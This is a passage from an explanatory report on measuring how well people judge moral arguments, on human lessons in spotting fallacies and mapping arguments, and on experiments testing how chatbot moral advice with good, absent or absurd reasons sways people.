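Circularity is another reason not to use the logician's definition of soundness. A circular argument is valid, since a claim follows from itself. If euthanasia is wrong, the argument in the table is also sound in the logician's sense, but it is still useless as an argument. The working definition can exclude it because a premise that only restates the conclusion is not a relevant reason for it.

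False factual premises are easy to demonstrate, but they test what people know as much as how they reason. The larger Finnish survey had this problem with an item on genetically modified food. Its researchers later thought that "the health risks are unknown" was a poor choice of fallacy, because whether it is a bad reason depends on the state of research, which some participants would know better than others. Designers can avoid the problem by giving everyone the relevant facts first, so that a false premise contradicts something on the same page.

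An argument that proves too much is flawed only if the arguer rejects the further conclusion. A stubborn opponent of vaccination might reply that washing babies is wrong too. That view would be odd, but it would make the argument consistent with the person's other beliefs. Designers therefore do best to choose a further conclusion that contradicts something stated in the argument.

### Four arguments about one question

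Suppose the question is whether the state should execute murderers or imprison them for life. The instructions tell Ana to assume that people serving life sentences are released only if a court finds them innocent. Designers then write four arguments.

| | For execution | For life imprisonment |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Murderers have wrongly taken another person's life. They deserve to lose their own lives in return, and execution makes sure they do. So the state should execute murderers rather than imprison them for life. | Courts sometimes convict innocent people of murder. The state must be able to release such people later, and execution makes that impossible. So the state should imprison murderers for life rather than execute them. |
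| Flawed | Murderers have wrongly taken another person's life. They deserve never to walk free again, and execution makes sure that they never will. So the state should execute murderers rather than imprison them for life. | Courts sometimes convict innocent people of murder. The state must never punish people who are innocent, and execution will sometimes do that. So the state should imprison murderers for life rather than execute them. |

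Each argument has 34 words, and the two in each column differ only in the middle sentence. Both flawed arguments prove too much. A murderer imprisoned for life will never walk free either, and prison also sometimes punishes the innocent, so neither reason favours one punishment over the other.

Replacing "execution" with "life imprisonment" in the middle sentence shows whether an argument has the flaw. In the flawed arguments, the sentence is still true, or at least as plausible as before. In the sound ones it becomes false, because imprisonment does not take a murderer's life in return for the victim's, and it leaves the state able to release the innocent. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty can both use this check and should get the same result.

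The two sound arguments reach opposite conclusions, like the pair about Baby Theresa. Perhaps nobody deserves to die, or perhaps some risk to the innocent is acceptable for the sake of justice. Ana is instructed to judge whether the reasons would support the conclusion if she granted the moral premises, so she doesn't have to decide which view is right.

Both arguments for execution rest on the unstated assumption that the state should give murderers what they deserve, which some philosophers deny. Because the sound and flawed versions share this assumption, it can't explain why a reader would accept one and reject the other. The main advantage of writing the arguments in pairs is that any weakness the designers have overlooked in the shared sentences affects both versions.

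The flawed arguments on both sides also have the same kind of flaw. If the flawed argument for execution were a personal attack and the one for prison a slippery slope, opponents of the death penalty would find it easy to reject the other side's bad argument and hard to reject their own. This difference in difficulty would look like bias in the results.

Small differences in wording can also spoil the comparison. The sound arguments are sound because their reason applies to one punishment alone, so a writer would naturally use the word "only" in them, as in "only execution does this". If this happened on every topic, people could get full marks by accepting whatever contained "only". *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (2024), a study of how people judge everyday arguments, describes the same worry about logic puzzles, where participants may learn during the session that negative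 conclusions tend to be correct.

Ana should read only one argument for each side of a topic, while other participants read the remaining two, and the combinations should rotate from topic to topic. If she read both versions of the argument for execution, she could find the flaw by comparing them and spotting the changed sentence. She couldn't do that outside a test, because arguments there don't come with a corrected copy.

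### Discernment and agreement in the grid

Suppose Ana opposes the death penalty and has equally clear views on the other topics. Over the test, she reads ten sound and ten flawed arguments for her own side, and ten of each for the other side. The invented figures below show how many of each kind she accepts.

| Ana | Own side, sound | Own side, flawed | Other side, sound | Other side, flawed | Discernment D | Agreement A |
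|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging only by the conclusion | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Before tutoring | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| After: fairer but no sharper | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| After: sharper about the other side only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After: sharper about both sides | 9 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

D means the same as in the basic design, and A is the share of arguments she accepts on her own side minus the share she accepts on the other side. Because each side has as many sound arguments as flawed ones, a person who judges arguments only by their conclusions gets a D of zero.

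The fourth row shows why designers should also report discernment for each side separately. Ana's D has doubled and she is better at criticizing her opponents' arguments, but she accepts flawed arguments for her own views as readily as before.

*On being drawn to different types of arguments* used this four-way design with 249 people in the United Kingdom, who judged 48 short arguments about the death penalty, compensation for victims of online fraud and the urgency of action on climate change. Each argument appealed to consequences, analogies, signs or authorities. For each of these forms, argumentation theory supplies critical questions, such as how likely the consequences are or whether the authority is an expert on the subject. The researchers used these questions as criteria, writing strong arguments that met them and weak ones that violated them. Each topic had one strong and one weak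 argument of every form on each side, and strong and weak arguments were about equally long.

When the quality of an argument and the reader's opinion pointed the same way, people judged 81% of the arguments correctly. When they pointed in opposite directions, this fell to 47%. Both D and A follow from these two figures. Let P be the share correct in the first case and Q the share correct in the second. In a balanced grid,

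D = P + Q − 1

A = P − Q

On average, people were 28 percentage points more likely to call an argument strong if it was strong (D = 0.28), and 34 points more likely if they agreed with its conclusion (A = 0.34). They recognised 58% of the weak arguments for their own view as weak, but only 36% of the strong arguments against it as strong.

The true bias might be somewhat smaller than these figures. Most participants agreed on two of the three topics, wanting quick action on the climate and opposing the return of the death penalty. If the researchers happened to write more convincing arguments for the popular side, the results would look like bias even if everyone judged fairly. A moral test should recruit people on both sides of each question, so that each argument supports one group's view and opposes the other's.

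Participants also saw the claim before the reason, and may sometimes have answered without reading the reason. They took a second or less in nearly a quarter of the trials, though leaving these answers out hardly changed the results. Putting the reasons first, as the four arguments about murder do, makes them harder to skip.

### Belief bias in syllogisms

Psychologists first built this kind of grid for formal logic, where nobody can dispute which answers are correct. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion. The syllogism "All mammals breathe air; whales breathe air; so whales are mammals" has a true conclusion but is invalid. "Everything with wings can fly; penguins have wings; so penguins can fly" is valid but has a false conclusion. People tend to accept the first kind too often and the second too rarely, which is called belief bias.

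In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) reported three experiments that independently varied whether a syllogism was valid and whether its conclusion was believable. Both strongly affected whether people accepted the conclusion, and believability had a bigger effect when the syllogism was invalid. Futility Closet's blog post about the work, *Logic and Belief* (2015), lists the acceptance rates.

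| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | 92% | 92% |
| Unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 8% |

On these figures, people paid no attention to logic when they liked the conclusion and quite a lot when they didn't. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. On the selective scrutiny account, people look at the conclusion first and examine the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. On the misinterpreted necessity account, they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily.

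In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged this approach, arguing that there might be no difference in reasoning to explain. Earlier researchers had subtracted one acceptance rate from another, which is as risky with syllogisms as with news headlines. Dube and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer and used the ratings to draw ROC curves. The curves bent in a way the older analysis ruled out. As *The neural correlates of belief bias* explains, their own analysis implied that a believable conclusion only lowers people's threshold for calling an argument valid.

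On the simplest bell-curve model, the 1983 figures give a d′ of 0 for believable conclusions and 1.3 for unbelievable ones, so the difference remains after switching from percentages to d′. But that model assumes that impressions of valid arguments vary as much as impressions of invalid ones. If impressions of valid arguments varied nearly twice as much, both rows of the table would lie on a single ROC curve with an area of 0.72, and people would be equally discerning about both kinds of conclusion. That is a lot of extra variation to assume, but the acceptance rates alone can't rule it out, which is why Dube and colleagues asked about confidence.

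Defenders of an older model replied that the curve is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they had in most earlier studies, and that the older model fits those studies well. Dube and colleagues stood by their view in a further reply. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, used a different signal detection model and also concluded that belief changes the threshold. Trippas and colleagues (2013), however, found that belief always affected the threshold but also affected accuracy among people of higher cognitive ability, with complex syllogisms and when there was no time limit. *The neural correlates of belief bias* also describes this work.

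For Ana's test, it is safer to expect a consistent effect on the threshold, but her circumstances resemble the exceptions because moral arguments are complicated and she can take as long as she likes over them. She should therefore rate her confidence in each answer, so that researchers can draw separate ROC curves for conclusions she likes and dislikes. If the results show that she has two thresholds, her tutor should teach her to apply the same standard to both sides, but if they show that she examines only unwelcome arguments, she needs practice finding faults in arguments she agrees with.

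### Checking the items before use

Designers are bad judges of their own arguments, since they know where they put the flaws. The first check is to show the arguments to experts without saying which are meant to be sound.

The first Finnish team did this with three scholars of argumentation and philosophy, who independently rated every argument from −2 (clearly a fallacy) to +2 (a strong argument). The team dropped any argument that at least one expert rated 0 or that the experts rated on opposite sides of 0. This left 53 of the 63 intended fallacies but only 29 of the 57 intended reasonable arguments, which suggests that experts find it easier to agree that an argument is bad than that it is good.

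Even unanimous experts can be wrong. One of the 29 reasonable arguments that survived advises gamblers to stop while they are ahead because winning streaks seldom last. Stopping may be wise, since the casino wins in the long run, but the argument comes close to the gambler's fallacy, because a streak on a fair roulette wheel gives no information about the next spin. The procedure also removed a correct statement that three tails in a row do not make heads more likely, though it hardly reads as an argument.

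The experts who check the arguments in a moral test should have different opinions on the topic, so that an argument doesn't pass just because everyone on the panel likes its conclusion. They should also describe the flaw in their own words, and designers should keep a flawed argument only if the experts find the planted flaw. Three people guessing at random whether an argument is flawed would all match the designers' label one time in eight, but they would almost never describe the same specific flaw.

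The second check is whether the arguments are persuasive, and ordinary readers are more useful for this than experts. By definition, a sophistical argument has to persuade somebody. In the larger Finnish survey, even supporters of nuclear power were not much persuaded by the fallacies in its favour, and the researchers could not say why. Absurd reasons like those in one experiment on AI advice would not work either, because almost any reader can reject them. A pilot group with mixed opinions should rate how convincing each argument is, so that designers can discard any argument, flawed or sound, that convinces nobody. *On being drawn to different types of arguments* describes a small pilot of this kind, in which ten people rated arguments on five topics and commented on them in writing. The researchers then kept three topics and revised some of the arguments.

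Choosing arguments in this way can make tutoring look more effective than it is. If designers keep the flawed arguments that fooled the most people in the pilot, some of these will have done so partly by chance and will fool fewer people the next time. Ana and everyone else would then seem to do better than the pilot group without having learned anything. Researchers should therefore judge tutoring against a comparison group that takes the same test, never against the pilot group.

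### Doubts about planted flaws

Some philosophers would object that informal fallacies are not flaws in themselves, because the same form of argument can be good or bad depending on its context. It is reasonable to believe that humans are changing the climate because 97% of climate scientists think so, but unreasonable to shorten the presidential term because the president is in favour, though both are appeals to authority. The first Finnish test rightly put them in different categories. Its treatment of slippery slopes is less convincing. It counted the argument that legalising cannabis would increase the use of other drugs as a fallacy, but this is a prediction, and the argument is only as weak as the evidence for it.

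Designers can answer much of this objection by labelling particular arguments in a stated context. The four arguments about murder, for example, come with a definition of life imprisonment. Designers should also avoid arguments whose quality depends on facts the reader does not have. The objection still partly holds, because real moral arguments run for pages or develop over a conversation. *On being drawn to different types of arguments* acknowledges that its own short items have this limit. Someone who does well on arguments of 34 words may lose track of the reasoning in a long essay, so a serious test would include some longer passages.

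People usually leave some premises unstated, and a charitable reader who supplies them may also repair the intended flaw. For example, Ana might read an argument that the state should replace execution with life imprisonment because it must never punish the innocent, and execution sometimes does. If she adds the premise that killing an innocent person is far worse than imprisoning one, the argument becomes a good one. She would then accept it and lose a mark.

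Generosity needs a limit, though, because any argument becomes valid if the reader adds the premise "if these reasons are true, so is the conclusion". A workable rule is that readers may fill in what the arguer obviously took for granted but may not supply a new reason. The comparison between killing and imprisoning is a new reason, because the argument as written is against any punishment of the innocent. Designers can explain this rule with examples in the instructions. They can also prevent this repair by changing the text, for instance to "must never punish people who are innocent, however mildly".

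It also helps to ask Ana for her reasons after some of her answers, as *On being drawn to different types of arguments* recommends for future studies. If she writes that the argument works only because killing is worse than imprisonment, she has seen the gap and has not been fooled. Researchers could report such answers separately. They should ask only after she has committed to an answer, because asking for reasons might make her look harder than she otherwise would.

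Planted flaws might also be easier to find than natural ones. A designer puts one defect into one sentence of a tidy argument, while a skilled advocate may spread a weak case over many sentences, surround it with true statements, and believe all of it. The 58 Finnish volunteers made very few errors, which suggests that textbook fallacies can be too easy. Planted flaws aren't always easy to find, though, since the people in the British study were right only 64% of the time. If designers change only a single word, planted flaws could even be harder to find than natural ones, but the task would then test proofreading.

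Arguments written to contain a known flaw can be artificial. The best remedy is to add a second set of arguments from newspapers, speeches and online discussions, and have experts identify the flaws afterwards. The experts will disagree more about these, so the answer key will be less reliable. But if tutoring improves people's discernment on both sets, the result is hard to attribute to the artificiality of the first or the uncertain labels of the second. If people improve only on the planted flaws, that would suggest they have learned how the designers write.

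Finally, one demonstrated flaw is enough to show that an argument is bad, but no amount of checking can prove that an argument is sound. "Sound" in the test can only mean that experts looked for flaws and found none, and the gambling argument shows that they can miss one. This is most unfair to the best judges, who may reject a supposedly sound argument because of a flaw the designers overlooked and be marked wrong.

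Using pairs limits the damage from an unnoticed flaw. If the flaw is in the sentences that both versions share, it should make a careful reader stricter about both, and the flawed version still has one more defect. A reader who rejects both for the shared flaw shows no discernment on that pair, so the comparison becomes less sensitive, but it does not reward wrong answers. An unnoticed flaw in the sentence unique to the sound version is more serious. To find such cases, researchers can collect the reasons people give for rejecting sound arguments and send them to new experts, without revealing who gave them or whether those people had received tutoring. If the experts agree with an objection, the researchers should drop that pair and recalculate everyone's score.

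## Teaching argument analysis without AI

Even if half an hour with a chatbot made Ana better at judging arguments, she might have learned just as much from a textbook in the same time. An AI tutor therefore has to do at least as well as lessons designed by people, and researchers have tested a few of those lessons against comparison groups.

### A half-hour lesson on fallacies

Philosophers since Aristotle have claimed that people who can recognise fallacies are harder to fool. Hruschka and Appel (2023), in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, tested this on 116 German undergraduates. Half of them spent about 32 minutes working through an online text. They first judged which of five arguments were fallacious. All five were, but only three of the 58 students said so. The text then explained what makes a reason relevant to a claim and taught five fallacies, including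 the straw man and the slippery slope. For each fallacy, it gave a worked example and two or three questions to ask about a suspect argument. Students also described the fallacies in their own words and answered multiple-choice questions with immediate feedback.

The other half, the control group, spent about 29 minutes on an identically structured lesson about fake news. Everyone took the tests seven to ten days later.

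The fallacy test had 12 flawed arguments. For each one, students earned a point for calling it fallacious and up to another point for naming or explaining the flaw. The fallacy group's combined score was 1.07 standard deviations higher than the control group's, a large effect for half an hour's reading.

The test also included three good arguments, but as in the larger Finnish survey they were unscored filler, so students could do well on the first part by rejecting every argument. A lesson that opens with five bad arguments and no good ones might encourage that. But suspicion alone doesn't help anyone explain a flaw, so the students probably did learn something about what is wrong with such arguments. They may also have started rejecting good ones. The data are public, so someone could check the responses to the three fillers, but three arguments are too few to settle whether this happened.

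Two details of the procedure may have inflated the result. Students answered four of the nine feedback questions at the start of the second session, so they had a short refresher just before the test. Hruschka also marked the explanations himself, and the paper does not mention hiding from him which lesson each student had taken.

Students also rated the accuracy of six real and six fake news stories. On a scale where 1 means perfect discernment and 0 means none, the fallacy group scored 0.16 and the control group 0.18, which is not a significant difference. Hruschka and Appel had predicted that the fallacy group would do better, but the control group had just studied fake news, which made it hard to outperform.

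The study does report an indirect benefit. Students who were good at fallacies also tended to be good at judging news (a correlation of 0.37). In a statistical model based on this link, the fallacy lesson had an estimated effect on news discernment of 0.06 through better fallacy skills and −0.08 through everything else that differed between the lessons. Together these make up the observed difference of −0.02. The gain is real only if skill with fallacies improves judgement of news, and the correlation might instead arise because careful students do well on both tests.

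The fallacy group rated news as slightly more accurate than the control group did (0.58 against 0.54, on a scale with a maximum of 1), and the difference did not depend on whether the news was real or fake. Hruschka and Appel suggest that teaching fallacies may avoid the general scepticism that lessons on fake news can cause. That is plausible, but they had no group without a lesson and took no ratings before the lessons, so the fallacy lesson may have left acceptance of real news unchanged, raised it, or lowered it less than the control group's lesson did.

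*Can video lectures on enthymemes improve adult learners' critical thinking* found that a short lecture on enthymemes (arguments with an unstated premise) did not significantly improve scores on a general critical thinking test or help people identify clickbait.

### Drawing arguments as maps

Argument mapping is a slower method, in which the learner draws the structure of an argument as a tree. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, taught it with free software and these conventions:

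1. The conclusion goes in a box at the top.
2. The claims that support it go underneath, below a green bracket labelled "because". Claims share a bracket if they work only in combination, and get separate brackets if each would support the conclusion without the other.
3. Any of these claims can have its own supporting claims below it.
4. Objections go below red brackets labelled "however".
5. A premise that the argument needs but the text leaves out goes in a box with a dashed border.

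The flawed argument for life imprisonment in Ana's test would look like this, with indents in place of brackets:

- The state should imprison murderers for life rather than execute them, because
  - the state must never punish people who are innocent;
  - execution will sometimes punish innocent people, because
    - courts sometimes convict innocent people of murder;
  - (unstated) life imprisonment never punishes innocent people.

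Ana has to write the last line to finish the map. She can then see that the line is false, because prison sometimes punishes the innocent too.

Cullen and colleagues taught mapping to 105 first-year students at Princeton in seven 12-week seminars of 15 students each. The students worked in twos and threes on excerpts from philosophy papers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion and Philippa Foot's work on killing and letting die. For homework they mapped new texts, filling in blanks for the first four weeks and then making maps from scratch. Instructors rarely explained the readings. They gave each student detailed written comments every week, often with a model solution, but withheld grades until the end of the semester.

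The researchers compared these students with 56 other Princeton freshmen, mainly ones who had wanted to join the seminar but found it full. Both groups took a Logical Reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start of the semester and a different version 85 days later. Half the students took the versions in the opposite order.

Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the comparison group answered 0.5 more. The difference in improvement was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 1.04. The seminar students had started with lower scores, and low scorers tend to improve more. After adjusting for this, Cullen and colleagues estimated the seminar's advantage at 1.5 questions instead of 2.1. The LSAT is multiple-choice, so students can't raise their scores merely by becoming more suspicious of arguments.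 The result is therefore better evidence of discernment than the fallacy score, although the LSAT does not measure how often someone would accept a bad argument encountered on its own.

A second comparison used essays on the same topics and readings. A grader who did not know who had written them scored 15 essays from seminar students and 44 from an introductory lecture course. On a nine-point scale for understanding the arguments, the seminar students averaged 7.5 and the lecture students 5.8.

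Students were not randomly assigned to the seminar, so it may have attracted keener students, who may have tried harder on the second test. The study also cannot show that the maps themselves helped, because the comparison group had no special teaching in argument analysis, while the seminar group had many hours of practice and three instructors to a class of 15. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe laboratory experiments, then under way, to compare diagrams with prose explanations.

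The choice of test also affects how large the gains appear. Many earlier studies of argument mapping had no comparison group, and most used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, whose two versions share some identical or barely altered questions. When students in other recent studies took both this test and the LSAT, their gains on the LSAT were only a third as large. Reusing questions could also make an AI tutor look more effective than it is.

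### Philosophers' shifting verdicts

Deanna Kuhn found in 1991 that philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. In a study by Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez, quoted in Florida State University's *Study Suggests Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers*, philosophy majors outperformed all other majors on verbal and logical reasoning, even after the researchers accounted for their stronger abilities at the start. Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) caution in *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers* that their measures don't show whether graduates use these abilities for truth and justice or for personal gain.

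Philosophers' moral judgments are surprisingly easy to shift. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that changing the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. They looked for the limits of this effect in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), a study of 497 philosophers and 921 academics from other fields.

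In one pair of cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one case, someone can save them by switching the boxcar to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can save them by pushing a hiker into its path. When participants saw the switch case first, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad. When they saw the push case first, 45% did, because people who had just condemned the push judged the switch more harshly. The shift was not significantly smaller among philosophers.

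Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other would have a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Across this scenario and a similar one, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of lives saved, and 79% did when they were worded in terms of deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

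These effects were no smaller when people were asked to think about other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues, or a stable opinion about them, did not show smaller shifts either. The study was large enough to detect fairly small differences between philosophers and other academics, but it was less able to detect such differences between groups of philosophers.

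In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) describe a later experiment with five kinds of framing. Framing again influenced moral philosophers overall, and not significantly less than it influenced laypeople. Philosophers seemed to resist one simple switch between "saved" and "killed", but Wiegmann conceded in the comments that this result would not remain significant after correcting for testing several effects.

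### Stable verdicts and good judgement of arguments

In these experiments, philosophers read about an act and rated it, or chose between two policies. They were not asked to assess arguments, so the results don't show that they are bad at it. The researchers had no answer key and could infer only that some judgments depended on things that should not matter.

Suppose Ana is undecided about the death penalty, and leans towards execution or prison depending on which side's sound argument she reads first. Her verdict is unstable, but in either order she might accept the two sound arguments and reject the two flawed ones, which would give her a perfect D of 1. Her uncle has opposed the death penalty for forty years. He accepts every argument against it and rejects every argument for it, so his verdict never changes and his D is zero.

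The two outcomes can still affect each other through myside bias, because when Ana changes her verdict, different arguments favour her side. Researchers should therefore randomise the order of the arguments in her test.

Skill with arguments may even help people defend verdicts they reached for poor reasons. One example involves the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, and so would justify treating the push as worse than the switch. In the first experiment, 62% of philosophers who saw the switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw the push first. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, concludes that philosophers were choosing principles to rationalise verdicts that the order had influenced. But the 2015 experiment did not find this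 effect among philosophers (59% against 62%), so the evidence for his explanation is mixed.

Philosophers disagree about how far someone can be better at analysing moral matters without also being better at judging moral problems. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports that philosophers widely believe they are better than others at analysing moral matters, but are more divided on whether they are also better at judging moral problems. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* (2021) argues that understanding and judging are too closely connected for philosophers to be better only at understanding.

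### Dose, delay and transfer

| | Hruschka and Appel | Cullen and colleagues | Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | About half an hour | At least 10 hours a week for 12 weeks, by design | A graduate degree in philosophy |
| Delay before testing | 7 to 10 days, then a short refresher | None beyond the end of the course | Varied from person to person |
| Test material | New arguments with six types of fallacy; news stories | Texts and questions very different from those in class | Well-known moral cases, with no arguments to assess |

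The half-hour lesson had the larger effect, 1.07 standard deviations against 0.71, but it isn't necessarily the better course. Its students were taught to name fallacies and then tested on that skill, while the seminar students had to do unfamiliar tasks on the LSAT. Only a trial that gave both groups the same test could show which teaches more.

More hours of teaching do not guarantee more learning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which a 40-hour lecture course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle. Cullen's students may have improved because they spent their time analysing real texts and correcting their mistakes, but nobody has tested this by varying the amount of practice or feedback in these courses.

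There is little evidence on how long the benefits last. *Lasting benefits of a web‑based training in understanding informal arguments* describes a 45-minute online lesson with a follow-up test several weeks later. Only 31 of the 100 students took that test, and they may have been the most motivated.

Trials should therefore compare a half-hour AI tutor with a half-hour text, and a longer AI course with argument mapping with human feedback. A chatbot could save the most on individual feedback, since few schools can afford three instructors for 15 students. These trials need to be larger than the existing ones. If AI tutoring were better than a good text by 0.3 standard deviations, a study with 58 people in each group, like Hruschka and Appel's, would have little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. A four-in-five chance would require about 175 people in each group.

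## Moral advice from a chatbot with good, absent or absurd reasons

The argument-mapping students had to work out each argument for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice can simply take its word.

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers on both sides (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They showed these answers to Americans, who then judged a trolley case. Among the 767 who could later identify the adviser and the advice, judgments tended to follow the advice. When the case involved pushing a stranger off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority view. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. Every answer came with an argument, so the experiment could not show whether the arguments mattered.

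Landes and colleagues studied that question in three experiments on everyday dilemmas, all with people in the United Kingdom. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then discovers they could get $300 for it online.

### Whether the adviser matters

If people defer to an adviser, we would expect them to care who the adviser is. In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice. The advice always favored the self-interested choice for some people and the altruistic choice for others. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD. People then indicated what should be done using a slider, scored from −50 (self-interested) to 50 (altruistic).

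Whether the advice was labelled as a philosopher's or a chatbot's, people who read self-interested advice answered lower than those who read altruistic advice, by about 13 points under one label and 15 under the other. The difference between the labels was not significant, but its 95% interval runs from roughly −13 to 9, so a large difference remains possible. People rated the philosopher's advice as more reliable than the chatbot's (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but they did not follow it noticeably more.

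The second experiment gave 490 people direct experience of a good or bad adviser. They first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. Then they tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either very useful or useless. The useless version told someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useless version's advice at −33.4 and the useful version's at 38.0. Finally, everyone returned to their original dilemma and read sensible advice from the first experiment, which they believed AdviceAI had just written.

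An adviser's bad record made no detectable difference to how far its advice moved people. In the researchers' model, self-interested advice moved people nearly 18 points towards the self-interested choice whichever adviser they had used. Altruistic advice moved them 6 points towards the altruistic choice if the adviser had been good and 11 if it had been bad, but that difference could easily be chance. Some people may have decided that the bad adviser was now working properly, since its rating recovered to 0.6 after the final advice.

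An adviser's record influences which adviser people say they want. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the share of dilemmas in which people preferred AI advice rose from 27% to 47% after they had seen how good it could be.

An adviser's track record can also affect persuasion when the questions have known answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions on topics such as physics and probability with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied on the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the inaccurate adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. Moral questions rarely come with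 such feedback. Yet people could see without it that AdviceAI's potted plants were useless, and its later advice still influenced them.

### Sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels

In the third experiment, Landes and colleagues gave all 663 participants the helpful version of AdviceAI and varied the reasons it offered. Participants judged a dilemma, used AdviceAI, and then judged the same dilemma again with a recommendation to take the self-interested option. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of advice, all about equally long. The texts for the laptop dilemma were as follows.

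| Reasons | What the advice contained | Average movement towards the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $300 is a fair market price, the extra $100 could pay for new technology or education, and the uncle will probably understand. | About 9.9 points |
| None | A recommendation to sell for more money, followed by a neutral summary of the uncle's offer and the online price. | 6.94 points |
| Absurd | Laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200, aliens may abduct the seller as a reward, and fortune-telling squirrels predict fame. | −6.93 points |

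The paper gives the figures for no reasons and absurd reasons. If the good-reasons and no-reasons groups were about equal in size, the figure for good reasons can be calculated from their combined average, which fell from 25.3 to 16.9. Those two groups did not differ significantly, but the no-reasons and absurd-reasons groups did. People who read the absurd reasons, about squirrels, moved away from the advice.

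Seven points is a small part of the slider. Someone who starts at 25 and defers completely to self-interested advice would move 75 points, to −50. An average shift of seven could mean that about one person in eleven did this while the rest ignored the advice, or that nearly everyone moved a little. Moving a slider also has no real consequences. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred AI advice to human advice, but that neither changed what they did when their choices had real stakes.

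### The "seems good enough" account

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one piece of advice at a time. A reader checks for obvious problems and, finding none, moves towards the recommendation because the chatbot made it. They compare this to using a chatbot to write code or a routine email, where people often check only that the result seems good enough to try. They think moral advice shouldn't be treated this way, since people who skip the reasons are unlikely to gain much moral understanding.

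The account fits all three experiments. A sensible text passes the check with or without a philosopher's name on it, and even when it follows the nonsense about potted plants. A bare recommendation also passes because it contains nothing obviously wrong, but the text about squirrels fails.

The results also fit the explanation that people need either a trusted adviser or decent reasons, but not both. The adviser with the bad record always gave reasons in its final advice, so nobody received a bare recommendation from it. If such a recommendation failed to persuade, it would suggest that the reasons had persuaded people when the adviser's record was bad, and that its good record had persuaded them when it gave no reasons. Jones and colleagues offer some support for this possibility. One of their experiments replaced the conversation with a hint that only named an answer as correct, and people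 who got feedback relied on these hints more when earlier ones had been right.

### Whether good reasons made a difference

Advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive than advice without reasons, but this does not show that the two are equally persuasive. The reported statistics imply that good reasons moved people about 3 points further, with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 7. At the top of that range, advice with good reasons would be twice as persuasive as advice without reasons. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points, which is nearly as large as the effect of advice without reasons. Showing convincingly that good reasons add less than 3 points would take roughly 900 people per group instead of about 220.

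The same good-reasons advice had moved people nearly 18 points in the second experiment. This time it moved them only about 10, a larger difference than we would expect from chance alone. If it had worked as well as before, the gap between good reasons and no reasons would have been about 11 points and statistically significant. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

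The reasons meant to be good may have been weak. In the first experiment, people rated the quality of the self-interested advice at only 39.2 out of 100 on average, against 78.9 for the altruistic advice. The laptop text leaves out the seller's promise and gives no evidence that the uncle will understand. People in the third experiment thought it had better reasons than the bare recommendation, but that is a low standard. Altruistic advice, whose reasons people rated highly, would have been a fairer test of whether good reasons persuade.

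Another difficulty is that participants could think of reasons themselves. The text without reasons reminds them that one buyer offers $200 and another $300, and the extra $100 is the main reason for selling online. Suppose Ana first chose the uncle without much thought. When the chatbot recommends the online buyer, she might reconsider, decide that $100 matters more than she had thought, and move the slider. She would have weighed a reason that the chatbot never gave her. The researchers could test this by asking people to list their thoughts after reading the recommendation. They could also use a dilemma in which only the adviser knows the relevant facts, so that people can't work out the reasons themselves.

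### Self-interested advice and the backfire effect

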